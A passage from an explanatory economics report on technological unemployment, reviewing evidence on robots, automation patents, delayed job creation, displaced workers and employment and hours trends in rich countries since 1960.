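By either method, each automation patent now eliminates more jobs than before, and each augmentation patent creates fewer. Augmentation patents also led to fewer new job titles after 1980. These results agree with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding, from very different data, that after 1987 automation displaced labour faster than new tasks reinstated it.

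The change is less certain than the table suggests. Neither estimate for automation before 1980 is distinguishable from zero, and the breakthrough estimates for those years are so imprecise that the differences between the two periods could be due to chance. The simple comparisons show clearer differences, but they do not establish cause. Autor and colleagues call their measures "too novel to warrant definitive conclusions" about whether automation has sped up. The measures are better at ranking occupations by exposure than at showing how far apart they are, and the lists of occupations and descriptions of their tasks differ between the two periods.

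### Evidence from Europe

According to Autor and colleagues, nobody had measured new work in this way outside the United States as of 2026. The closest European evidence is on the growth of occupations. Eurofound, an EU research agency, reports nearly 30 million net new jobs in the EU in less than a generation, most of them in services and in well-paid professional occupations. That resembles the upper part of the American pattern, but Eurofound counts jobs in both old and new kinds of work, so a hospital that hires a hundred more nurses adds a hundred jobs to the total even if none of them involves new work.

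## What robots did to jobs in firms, industries and regions

Industrial robots make it easier to study whether new technology creates more jobs than it destroys, which comparisons between occupations cannot show, because robots are a clear case of process innovation and researchers can count them. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry association, defines them as automatic, reprogrammable machines that can do different tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. This excludes looms and lifts, which each have only one purpose. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) reports that the number of robots in the United States and western Europe grew fourfold between 1993 and 2007, an increase of only one robot per thousand workers in the United States and 1.6 in western Europe.

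### Spanish firms with and without robots

In one group of almost 100 Spanish manufacturers, firms that began using robots between 1990 and 1998 increased their workforce by more than 50 percent between 1998 and 2016, while firms that never used robots cut theirs by more than 20 percent. The figures come from *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2020), which used an annual survey of about 1,900 manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. The gap overstates the effect of robots because the firms that bought them were already larger and more productive.

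To correct for this, Koch and his co-authors compared changes at firms that did and did not adopt robots, weighting the firms so that the two groups were similar beforehand. Adopters' output rose by 20 to 25 percent within four years and their employment by about 10 percent, including among low-skilled workers. A firm with 100 workers would therefore have 110 and produce almost a quarter more, using about 11 percent less labour per unit. Some firms may still have bought robots because they already expected more orders, which this method does not correct for.

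Firms without robots lost roughly 10 percent of their jobs when robot users' share of their industry's sales rose from zero to a half. The 10 percent gain for adopters is measured against other firms in the same industry and year, so adopters can be 10 percent ahead without having grown if the other firms shrink by 10 percent. For an industry where robot users make half the sales, Koch and colleagues' simplest estimates imply about 1 percent more jobs at robot users than if no firm had robots, and about 8 percent fewer at the rest. The losses are uncertain, because when the researchers measured robot use by the industry's stock of robots instead of by sales, the effect on firms without robots was too small to distinguish from zero.

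### How French industries lost jobs while adopters grew

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, calculated the effect on whole industries. Of the 55,390 French manufacturers they studied, only 598 bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed a fifth of the workers. Hours worked at these firms grew 10.9 percent more than at similar firms in the same industry and area. The difference fell to 5.4 percent when the researchers gave larger firms more weight, and to 3.5 percent when they accounted for robots at competing firms.

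The researchers measured the effect on competitors by comparing firms in the same main industry that sold different mixes of products. For example, if two furniture makers both sell chairs but one also sells metal shelving, which several robot users make, the one selling shelving faces more competition from firms with robots. When robot users' share of a firm's markets was 10 percentage points higher, its employment fell by 2.5 percent relative to similar firms.

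Here are their results for an industry with 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them at firms that adopt robots:

| | Change in jobs |
|---|---|
| Adopters' gains from their own robots | +70 |
| Losses to competition from adopters | −390 |
| Whole industry | −320 |

The industry loses 3.2 percent of its jobs, but this estimate is very uncertain. The effect of competition could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 7 percent of the industry's jobs. The same calculation for value added gives a fall of nearly 2 percent, which is odd for industries whose costs had gone down. Chance or lower prices could explain the fall, but robots may also have been most common in markets that were already shrinking. The comparison has no source of random variation to distinguish between these explanations, and the version in an economics journal describes the result as an "overall negative association".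 The comparison also leaves out jobs that cheaper goods create in other industries.

Bisio and colleagues (2025), cited by Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, found a similar pattern among Italian firms from 2011 to 2019. Automation raised employment at the average adopter, especially at small firms, but mostly displaced workers at medium and large ones. Firms that did not automate lost sales and jobs, and the effect on the sector as a whole was slightly negative.

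### A more favourable result from France

Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022), in *Modern Manufacturing Capital, Labor Demand, and Product Market Dynamics*, reached the opposite conclusion about French industries. They studied manufacturers from 1995 to 2017 and counted a wider range of equipment, including automatic conveyor belts and computer-controlled machine tools.

Their method used the fact that French firms tend to buy machines from particular foreign suppliers. If a supplier gains customers elsewhere in Europe, its machines have probably become better or cheaper, which gives its French customers a reason to automate that is unrelated to their own sales. At these firms, 10 percent more automation led to about 3.7 percent more jobs. In whole industries, the gain was about 9.3 percent, or 5.9 percent excluding firms that had opened or closed.

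Competitors also lost jobs in this study, but many were abroad. Industries gained jobs only where import competition was above the median, with no clear effect in the rest. A French factory that automates may take orders from an Italian one, which in terms of the compensation theory is business stealing between countries. French employment then rises even if employment in Europe does not.

The wider range of equipment probably also explains part of the disagreement, because some machines help a factory produce more without taking over its workers' tasks. *The local labor market effects of modern manufacturing capital* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2023) reports that French areas that invested more in modern equipment gained jobs and higher wages. An earlier study by Aghion and others, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that automation reduced employment in French regions. Bonfiglioli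 and colleagues (2024), who studied French robot imports from 1994 to 2013, also found evidence of job losses after separating the effect of automation from that of rising demand. The evidence on robots in France is therefore less favourable than that on modern machinery in general.

### Industries in seventeen countries

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. To separate the effect of robots from other causes of growth, it used differences in how well robots could do each industry's tasks. For example, an industry with a lot of welding had more reason to buy robots than one with little.

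They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, raising productivity by roughly 5 percent over the whole period. Robots also lowered the prices of the industries' goods, which is the first step in the price channel. They found no significant fall in total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of it declined. This does not prove that no jobs disappeared, since a modest loss could be too small for the data to detect.

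Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reanalysed Graetz and Michaels's data and found that some of the results depended on including industries with hardly any robots. In industries that did use robots, the workers who fared worse appeared to be middle-skilled rather than low-skilled. In one version of the estimates, robots also lowered wages. They advised caution about one of the measures Graetz and Michaels used to identify the effect of robots.

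### Local labour markets in the United States

Regional studies include many jobs that industry studies miss, such as those in shops and restaurants where factory workers spend their pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007.

They measured each area's exposure to robots by multiplying the number of robots each industry added per thousand workers by that industry's share of local jobs, then adding up the results. If car makers add 20 robots per thousand of their workers, and 5 percent of an area's employees make cars, the car industry adds one robot per thousand workers to the area's exposure. To exclude causes of automation specific to the United States, such as a labour dispute in one industry, they based their estimates on each industry's adoption of robots in European countries.

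One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77 percent, compared with areas that had no exposure. This works out at about six jobs lost per robot. Leaving out Detroit, the area with the most exposure, gave similar results, and the exposed areas had not already been doing worse between 1970 and 1990. The main remaining doubt is whether something else harmed the same industries in America and Europe, although adjusting for Chinese imports made little difference.

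Extending the period to 2014 reduces the employment effect to 0.25 points and raises the wage effect to about 1.1 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that the continued fall in local wages may have brought some jobs back, as the wage channel predicts.

### From regional to national effects

A regional estimate measures only the difference between places with more robots and places with fewer. Anything that robots do to every region equally drops out of the comparison. Suppose a country has two equally large regions, and factories in region A install robots. Each row below assumes a different effect common to both regions:

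| Change in jobs common to both regions | Region A | Region B | Difference | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +500 | −500 | +500 | −1,000 | 0 |
| None | −1,000 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| −250 | −1,250 | −250 | −1,000 | −1,500 |

All three cases produce the same regional estimate. In the top row, region B gains because its residents buy cheaper goods from A and own shares in A's factories, and compensation is complete for the country as a whole. In the bottom row, A's unemployed workers buy less from both regions, so the national loss is larger than the local one.

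Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model to estimate the common effect. In the model, robots in one area make goods cheaper across the country, and households everywhere share the extra profits. They assume, from outside evidence, that robots cut the cost of a task by about 30 percent and that each does the work of three people. They then set the model's remaining numbers so that it reproduces their local estimates, and calculate what happens to the country as a whole:

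| Effect of one more robot per thousand workers | Compared with other areas | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population in work | −0.39 points | −0.20 points |
| Hourly wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs per robot | about −6 | −3.3 |

By this estimate, benefits to the rest of the country offset about half of the local loss. The national loss is about 400,000 jobs, which is small for a country the size of the United States.

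Acemoglu and Restrepo urge more caution about the national figures than the local ones. Reasonable changes to individual assumptions made little difference, but every version of the model has the same basic structure. Nationally, employment falls by about 0.5 percent when wages fall by 0.42 percent, which implies that people are quite ready to stop working when pay drops. Gregory and colleagues assumed a response less than half as strong for Europe. If Americans responded as weakly, robots would lower pay more and reduce employment less. The model also leaves out any new tasks that firms develop because labour has become cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that such effects may emerge slowly, so even a correct estimate for 2007 may not be the final result.

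### German manufacturing and services

*The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) used a similar measure of exposure to study German regions from 1994 to 2014. Robots displaced manufacturing jobs there too, but new jobs in services fully offset the loss. *German Robots* (2017), an earlier version of the research, estimated that each robot displaced two manufacturing jobs. The total was about 275,000 jobs, or 23 percent of the decline in German manufacturing employment over the period.

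Relative to other regions, the exposed regions saw full compensation in jobs. As the two-region example shows, this does not establish the effect on Germany as a whole. In their 2018 presentation *Adjusting to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues acknowledged that they needed a model to get from regional to national effects, and they borrowed one from Acemoglu and Restrepo. They also found that robots raised labour productivity but lowered wages and labour's share of income.

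### Why the United States and Germany differ

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute a little over a third of the American job losses to manufacturing and the rest to industries that serve local customers. Dividing their six jobs per robot in that proportion gives this rough comparison:

| Jobs per robot, compared with less exposed regions | United States, 1990–2007 | Germany, 1994–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | about −2 | −2 |
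| Other industries | about −4 | +2 |
| Total | about −6 | 0 |

Manufacturing losses per robot are similar, although Acemoglu and colleagues (2025) describe the German effects as smaller. The effects on the rest of the local economy differ much more, so a good explanation has to account for what happened in services.

Retraining within firms explains part of the difference between Germany and America. Dauth and his co-authors found that robots did not make German manufacturing workers more likely to lose their jobs. Many moved to new tasks in the same plant, and the researchers mention laws that make dismissal expensive. German unions and works councils, which have a say in job cuts, probably also encouraged firms to retrain people. Workers who stay employed keep spending in local shops, whereas in America builders, shops and personal services lost jobs as local incomes fell.

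German factories cut jobs mainly by hiring fewer young people. A school leaver who cannot get a factory job can train for a service job more easily than a 50-year-old machinist can, which may help explain why services grew as manufacturing shrank. According to a university summary of the study, *Arbeitsmärkte in Zeiten von Robotertechnik*, young people in exposed regions shifted from vocational training towards higher education.

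A shortage of workers could have made this adjustment easier. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the faster spread of robots in Europe largely to faster ageing. When many workers are about to retire, a factory can cut jobs without dismissing anyone, and some robots do jobs it would have struggled to fill. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) cites research by Adachi and colleagues that fits this explanation, in which robots did not reduce total employment in Japan, another ageing country.

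Exports alone are a less convincing explanation. German manufacturing lost two jobs per robot, even though Germany exports a much larger share of its output than the United States does and its factories could therefore win foreign customers by cutting costs, as the French results suggest. Exports could have helped services indirectly by bringing income to exposed regions. In Spain, Koch and colleagues found that exporters that adopted robots gained no more jobs than other adopters.

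The German gains were mostly in business services, which include temporary staffing, cleaning and engineering firms. If a car maker hires an outside company to do work its own employees used to do, a manufacturing job becomes a service job in the statistics, although the work is the same. Some of the apparent compensation could be such outsourcing.

Other European results are mixed and do not support a simple contrast with America. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz report that Dottori (2021) found no loss of total employment in Italian local labour markets from 1990 to 2016. But Chiacchio and colleagues (2018) compared regions in six European countries, including Germany, from 1995 to 2007 and found lower employment rates where firms had adopted more robots.

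## How long compensation takes and who receives the new jobs

Between 1994 and 2014, German regions that installed more robots lost no more jobs overall than other regions. But twenty years is about half a working life, and the total does not show how long people went without work or who got the new service jobs.

### Why losses can come first

A firm that already has customers can use a new machine as soon as it works. New jobs usually take longer to appear, because somebody has to develop a product and find buyers for it before hiring many people. Esposito and Zhang compare two uses of the same AI tool. An established software company uses it to answer support requests and soon needs less staff time for each answer. An entrepreneur uses it to write a program and quickly has a prototype, but still has no customers.

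In Esposito and Zhang's model, better technology first increases the number of unfinished projects, and products follow later. If people start 100 extra projects a year, roughly 7 would be on the market after one year and 27 after two, at the model's initial completion rate of about 16 percent a year. The average project takes almost five years to succeed or fail. They chose these rates for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

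Existing firms also need time to add equipment and find customers before lower costs can increase their sales. Workers may have to retrain or move to another city before they can take the new jobs.

New work also takes time to appear in official payroll statistics. A founder may work alone or pay freelancers for a year or more before putting anyone on a payroll. In 2024 the number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million, while private payrolls grew by only 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time, and the count does not show how many of them AI helped create. Esposito and Zhang calculate that if new work took one to three years on average to reach the payroll figures, a real fall in hours of 0.23 percent would look like a fall of 0.6 to 1 percent, and a recovery that took seven years would seem to take eight to twelve.

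### Sudden and gradual change

The size of the temporary loss depends heavily on how fast the technology arrives. Esposito and Zhang simulated a 50 percent improvement in AI efficiency together with a 25 percent cut in the basic effort of starting a project. "Hired hours" are the hours employees work, excluding those of founders working for themselves.

| Time over which the efficiency gain arrives | Largest fall in hired hours | Years until hours recover |
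|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.58% | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 1.09% | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 0.40% | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7.3 |

When the gain comes slowly, sales and new products grow while firms are still automating, so hours worked fall much less. Hours recover later only because the automation takes longer.

These recovery times depend on several assumptions. If existing products never sell more and only new ones restore the lost hours, recovery takes about 11 years however fast the gain arrives. If people respond to higher incomes by taking a lot more free time, hours are still below their old level 25 years after a sudden gain, even though people consume more. The model also assumes no unemployment. After a sudden gain, real wages initially drop by 9 percent, and people choose to work less because work pays less. If wages did not fall, firms would have reason to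 automate more tasks, and the loss of hours would probably be larger.

Many technologies spread slowly. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied why AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work of its telephone operators, even though inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s. But a change that takes decades to spread across a country can still happen suddenly in a particular town, as it did for many of the operators.

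### Why repeated innovation leaves a permanent gap

Keynes's definition of technological unemployment implies that delay alone keeps some jobs missing for as long as labour-saving innovation continues. The number missing depends on how long replacement takes. Suppose new methods eliminate 100 jobs every year, and the economy replaces each year's losses over the following four years, at 25 jobs a year. By the end of the fourth year 250 jobs are missing, and the total stays at that level even though every lost job is eventually replaced.

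| End of year | Missing from year 1 | From year 2 | From year 3 | From year 4 | From year 5 | Total missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | | | 100 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | | | | 175 |
| 3 | 50 | 75 | 100 | | | 225 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | | 250 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 250 |

By the end of year 5, the economy has replaced every job it lost in year 1, but 250 jobs are still missing. The number stays at 250 for as long as the pattern continues, because

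missing jobs = jobs lost each year × average years until replacement

Here the average delay is two and a half years. If innovation sped up and eliminated 150 jobs a year, the gap would grow to 375. If innovation stopped, the gap would close within four years. Some of the people who lost their jobs will retire or stop looking for work, so not all of them will be counted as unemployed.

The formula counts jobs but doesn't track who gets them, and the people waiting may fare very differently. From year 5 onwards, 100 jobs disappear and 100 new ones appear each year. If employers always hire the people who lost their jobs most recently, the 250 who were already waiting never work again.

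### New firms in the American computer era

To see where jobs came from as computers spread, Esposito and Zhang divided American firms into those that had employees before 1978 and those that first hired somebody in 1978 or later:

| Millions of payroll jobs | 1978 | 1983 | 1988 | 1993 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms from before 1978 | 67.7 | 62.1 | 63.5 | 60.1 | 62.0 |
| Firms from 1978 or later | 2.6 | 11.9 | 24.9 | 33.0 | 45.7 |
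| Total | 70.3 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 93.1 | 107.7 |

By 1998 the newer firms had 42 percent of all payroll jobs, while the older ones had lost a net 5.7 million. Firms that opened in a given year together still had about 80 percent of their original number of jobs five years later, even though some had closed.

These figures do not show how computers affected employment, because new firms gradually replace old ones in any economy and the older group could only lose firms. The national totals also do not show job losses coming before gains, since total employment was above its 1978 level in every year of the table.

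Esposito and Zhang found evidence for that sequence by comparing 84 industries according to how exposed their occupations were to automation patents. By 1982, employment at older firms in industries with exposure one standard deviation higher had fallen behind by about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 workforce, and the gain at newer firms was less than 1 percent. By 1998, the older firms' shortfall was about 9 percent and the newer firms' gain was about 6 percent.

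Only the estimate of the early loss is reasonably precise. The true figure for newer firms in 1998 could plausibly be anywhere from an 8 percent loss to a 20 percent gain. The early loss also coincided with two recessions, which may have hit the exposed industries harder for other reasons. Esposito and Zhang accept that their results do not establish a delay of three to five years between losses and gains. Both work at micro1, an AI company with a commercial interest in the conclusion that job losses from AI are visible before the jobs it creates.

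### British wages from 1790 to 1840

Britain during the Industrial Revolution is the best-known possible example of a very long delay. The economic historian Robert Allen called the years from about 1790 to 1840 "Engels' pause", a period when output grew quickly but working-class wages barely rose. On commonly cited estimates, output per person grew by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12 percent. From 1840 to 1900 real wages rose by 123 percent, faster than output per worker. If machines caused the pause, many workers did not live to see the wage gains that their grandchildren received.

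Historians disagree about whether the pause happened. Gregory Clark argues that the usual figures understate wage growth and overstate output growth. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf find that the pause largely disappears once they allow for changes in the number of days people worked each year. War and tariffs kept food expensive, which would have held real wages down even without machines. Because the dispute is about pay, it offers little evidence of how long it took to replace lost jobs.

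### American telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T mechanised exchanges serving more than half of the US network. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched at different times. For example, Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, got it in 1939.

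In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of young telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent as soon as the exchange switched to automatic dialing. Nearly all operators were young, white, American-born women, and this group lost almost 2 percent of its jobs. Because operators stayed in the job only briefly, the change may have taken away a possible first job for 10 to 15 percent of women in the cohorts with the most operators.

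Young women who entered the labour market after telephone switchboards were automated were just as likely to have work. The share of employed young women working as telephone operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share in secretarial work by 0.5. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, which paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Teenagers more often went into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent.

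Most of the growth in secretarial work took place in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross's interpretation is that firms created this new work because suitable workers had become available, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of new tasks predicts. Cheaper telephone service does not seem to explain the new jobs, because dial switching raised productivity little.

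Researchers found weaker compensation in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression, when employers needed fewer extra office and restaurant staff.

The finding for later cohorts is less certain than it sounds. The number of lost jobs equaled 0.66 percent of all young women in the group, employed or not. The estimated change in the group's employment rate was close to zero, give or take about 0.8 percentage points, so a fall as large as the number of lost jobs is unlikely but possible. The wage data are weaker still and are consistent with a rise or fall of 10 percent.

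Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to follow them to the next census, because many had married and changed their names. In both cities that had switched and cities that had not, they compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Ten years later, operators who had been over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have a job of any kind if their city had switched. Operators of all ages who still worked were in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less. Some, especially the older ones, had moved away.

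A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau followed 78 displaced telephone operators in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18 of them and other employers had hired 33. The other 27 had apparently not found work. Many of those with new jobs had spent time unemployed and earned less than before. Compensation was therefore incomplete for the displaced operators, even if it may have been complete for young women as a group.

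### Careers in declining occupations in Sweden

Occupations often shrink more gradually than this, which gives people more time to leave. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2022), Edin, Evans and colleagues followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013. They used American records to identify occupations that had shrunk by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s, mostly because of technology. They then compared Swedes who had worked in those occupations in 1985 with similar people in other occupations.

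| Loss over 28 years | Share of total earnings | In years of average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with similar workers | about 5% | 1.4 |
| Compared with similar workers in similar occupations and industries | about 2% | 0.6 |
| Lowest-paid third of each occupation | 8–11% | 2.2–3.1 |

The loss of employment was smaller, at 1 to 2 percent, or roughly three to seven months over the whole period. Unemployment accounted for about a third of that lost time and retraining for just under a tenth. Some middle-aged workers also retired slightly early.

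Edin and colleagues consider these figures upper bounds, because workers in other occupations probably gained from technology. If it raised their earnings by 2 percent and lowered earnings in the declining occupations by 3 percent, the comparison would show a loss of 5 percent. Swedish wages were also rising throughout the period, so a worker could fall behind others and still earn more than in 1985.

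Edin and colleagues found similarly modest average losses in Sweden and the United States, although the US estimates are less precise. Conditions in Sweden may have been unusually favorable for workers who lost an occupation, because the country had strong unions and spent heavily on retraining. There is some evidence that the retraining raised earnings. Losses in Sweden were worse during recessions. The study covers people who already had jobs in 1985, so it leaves out young people who would have entered the declining occupations later.

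### Earnings after losing a job

The Swedish averages include many people who left a shrinking occupation when they chose to or stayed in it until they retired. Losing a job is usually more costly. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in American workers' earnings after they lose a job, so it would explain about 9 percentage points of a 20 percent fall.

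*Technological change and the consequences of job loss* measures technological change by how much employers' demands for computer and software skills grew in online job adverts for each occupation between 2007 and 2017. Workers who lost jobs in the occupations that changed most suffered the largest earnings losses. Their old occupations still had vacancies, but they lacked the skills these now required, so they moved to lower-paid occupations where their existing skills were enough. According to a summary of the research, workers who switched occupation account for the larger losses.

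The estimate covers people who lost their jobs through no fault of their own, whether or not technology was the cause. It measures how much technology hampers recovery after a job loss, not how many jobs it eliminated. It also means that an occupation can regain all its lost jobs without helping the people who used to hold them.

Technology that creates jobs in an occupation can still harm people who already work in it. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues used the text of patents to separate labour-saving technology from technology that augments workers, and linked both to the earnings of individual Americans. Labour-saving technology predicted lower earnings and more job losses for all kinds of workers. Augmenting technology went with higher employment and total wages in the occupation, but lower earnings growth for existing workers, mainly older or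 highly paid ones.

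## Whether the offsets were complete in rich countries since 1960

Experienced telephone operators did badly in cities where young women as a group found as much work as before. The experience of displaced workers is therefore weak evidence of whether a whole economy makes up for lost jobs, and national totals are needed. Totals for the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom rule out a large and lasting collapse in paid work since 1960. There could still have been a smaller shortfall, depending on how work is measured.

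### Jobs and population

In May 2026, 670 million people in the OECD's mostly rich member countries had jobs, about 26 percent more than in 2001 (OECD, 2026). Roughly nine-tenths of that increase only kept up with population growth. The share of people aged 15 and over with a job was 56.5 percent in 1991, 56.2 percent in 2000 and 57.6 percent in 2025, according to FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for OECD Members* (2026), so it grew by about a fortieth after 2000.

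That measure includes pensioners, so it falls as a country ages. Among people aged 15 to 64, the OECD-wide employment rate reached a record 70.4 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026), a press report on OECD figures. The OECD's other average, which counts each country equally, was 72.1 percent in the first quarter.

National employment rates have changed more over longer periods. In the United States, 56 percent of people aged 16 and over had a job in 1960, 64 percent in 2000 and just under 60 percent in 2025. In Britain the rate for people aged 16 to 64 was about 72 percent in 1971, 66 percent in 1983 and 75 percent recently. Japan's rate for everyone aged 15 and over fell from 68 percent in 1960 to below 57 percent in 2012, largely because the population aged, and then recovered to about 62 percent. Rates in Germany, France and Italy fell in the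 1970s and 1980s and have recovered much of that loss since 1990.

### Hours of work

The next table shows employment rates and hours of work. The hours are OECD data reprinted in *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026) by JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute. The employment rates are rounded OECD figures for people aged 15 to 64. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of paid hours per person of working age, and the last column shows the change in this measure.

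| | Employed, 1990 | Employed, 2016 | Employed, 2024 | Hours per worker, 1990 | Hours per worker, 2016 | Hours per working-age person, 1990–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 69% | 72% | 1,878 | 1,822 | −7% |
| Japan | 69% | 74% | 80% | 2,031 | 1,714 | −9% |
| Germany | 64% | 75% | 77% | 1,573 | 1,396 | +4% |
| France | 60% | 64% | 69% | 1,645 | 1,507 | −2% |
| Italy | 53% | 57% | 62% | 1,864 | 1,692 | −2% |
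| United Kingdom | 73% | 74% | 75% | 1,617 | 1,541 | −3% |

Between 1990 and 2016 the employment rate rose in five of the six countries, while hours per working-age person fell in five of the six. The changes in France and Italy are small enough that a revision to the data could reverse them, and the German figures for 1990 cover only the west. JILPT warns that the hours figures are suitable for following one country over time but not for ranking countries, because national statisticians count hours differently.

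The decline in hours started long before 1990. The average German worker worked 1,972 hours in 1970 and 1,465 in 2000, according to FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for Germany*, and 1,332 in 2024, according to DBnomics' *Germany* (2025), a fall of almost a third since 1970. If Germans still worked the hours of 1970, about two-thirds of today's workers could do all of today's work. French hours have fallen by a similar proportion over a longer period, from an average of 2,188 in 1960, according to FRED's *Average Annual Hours Worked by Persons Engaged for France* (2026).

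### Men and women

The totals also combine a large rise in women's employment with a fall in men's. Economists usually look at ages 25 to 54 to leave out students and pensioners. In the United States, about 43 percent of women of that age were working or looking for work in 1960, and about 78 percent are now. The share for men fell from 97 to 89 percent. In the late 1960s about one American man in twenty in this age group had no job, compared with about one in seven today.

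British figures for all people of working age show the same pattern. Men's employment rate fell from about 92 percent in 1971 to 78 percent recently, while women's rose from about 53 to 72 percent. Men's employment fell partly because they stayed in education longer and retired earlier. In Japan, Germany, France and Italy, employment among women aged 25 to 54 has risen by more than ten percentage points since 1990. Men's employment has fallen unusually little in Japan, where more than nine in ten men of this age still work.

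Steady total employment is weak evidence that the men who lost factory jobs found new work, because many of the new jobs were in schools, hospitals and offices and went to women who had not been in paid work before. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney reviewed the explanations for falling American employment between 1999 and 2018 and judged that the most important was weaker demand for labour, caused mainly by Chinese imports and, to a lesser extent, robots. Their conclusion covers only two decades in one country, but it makes it hard to attribute the whole decline in men's employment to choice.

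### Unemployment

Europe's record looks worse when measured by unemployment than by employment. The unemployment figures up to 1999 follow American definitions, and those for 2024 are the countries' own headline rates.

| Percent of the labour force | 1960 | 1980 | 1999 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.5 | 7.1 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Japan | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Germany | 1.1 | 2.8 | 8.7 | 3.4 |
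| France | 1.5 | 6.5 | 11.2 | 7.4 |
| Italy | 3.7 | 4.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| United Kingdom | 2.2 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Unemployment in any single year depends partly on the business cycle, but the long rise in continental Europe is too large for that to explain. Since 1999 unemployment has fallen by more than half in Germany and by over a third in France and Italy, while technology kept advancing, so there was more reason to think that compensation had failed there in 1999 than there is now. Unemployment was also lowest in the 1960s, when productivity was growing fastest. If labour-saving technology caused the European rise, it must have done so together with something else that changed in the 1970s and changed again after 2000.

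The OECD (2026) put unemployment across its members at 4.9 percent in July 2026, close to the record low of 4.8 percent in June 2023. But unemployment in the median member country rose from 5.4 to 5.7 percent in the year to May 2026, and in about a third of member countries real wages are still below their level of five years earlier.

### Whether people chose shorter hours

Falling hours are a benefit of new technology if people work less because they are richer and want more free time, but a form of hidden unemployment if there isn't enough work.

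Timo Boppart and Per Krusell made the best-known recent case for choice in a 2020 article on labour supply. They observed that hours per person have fallen by a little under half a percent a year in many countries since the late nineteenth century, while productivity and consumption grew steadily. Standard growth models assume that higher pay leaves hours unchanged, because the wish to earn more and the wish for more free time cancel out. Boppart and Krusell instead let the wish for free time win by a small, constant margin, ν, which gives two simple rules:

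growth of hours = −ν × growth of productivity

growth of consumption = (1 − ν) × growth of productivity

If ν is 0.2, people in effect take a fifth of the gains from technology as free time. When productivity grows by 2 percent a year, hours fall by 0.4 percent a year and consumption grows by 1.6 percent. After fifty years, people work about 18 percent less and consume more than twice as much.

The model shows that the long decline in hours is consistent with workers' choices, but a lasting shortage of work could also explain it. The value of ν also comes from the decline it is meant to explain. German hours offer a better test. They fell from 1,972 to 1,885 between 1970 and 1973, a faster rate than in any later decade. Lack of work cannot explain that fall, because West German unemployment was around 1 percent at the time and employers were recruiting workers from Turkey and Yugoslavia.

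Later reductions in working hours had more to do with fear of job losses. In 1984 West German metalworkers went on strike for a 35-hour week, which their union promoted as a way to share out the work, and France legislated for 35 hours around 2000 with a similar aim. Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote (2005) argue that such policies, which unions in declining industries campaigned for, account for most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States. Jennifer Hunt found that after the German reductions, hourly pay rose to make up for the shorter week, with no clear gain in jobs.

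In the early 1970s western Europeans worked more than Americans, but by the mid-1990s Americans worked about 50 percent more than the Germans, French and Italians. Edward Prescott (2004) attributed nearly all of this change to higher European taxes, which reduce the reward for an extra hour of work, rather than to technology or unions. His explanation requires people to respond to after-tax pay much more strongly than most studies of individual workers suggest.

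Some of the jobs that appear in the statistics as compensation replaced unpaid work at home. When a family buys meals and childcare that it used to provide for itself, paid employment rises even if the total amount of work does not. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst used American time diaries from 1965 to 2003 and found that leisure grew by roughly six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women. Men gained it by doing less paid work, and women by doing less housework.

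### Early models of whole economies

Economists cannot tell from trends which channels were operating or how strong they were, so some built models of entire economies. Vivarelli describes several from the 1980s, and their results conflict.

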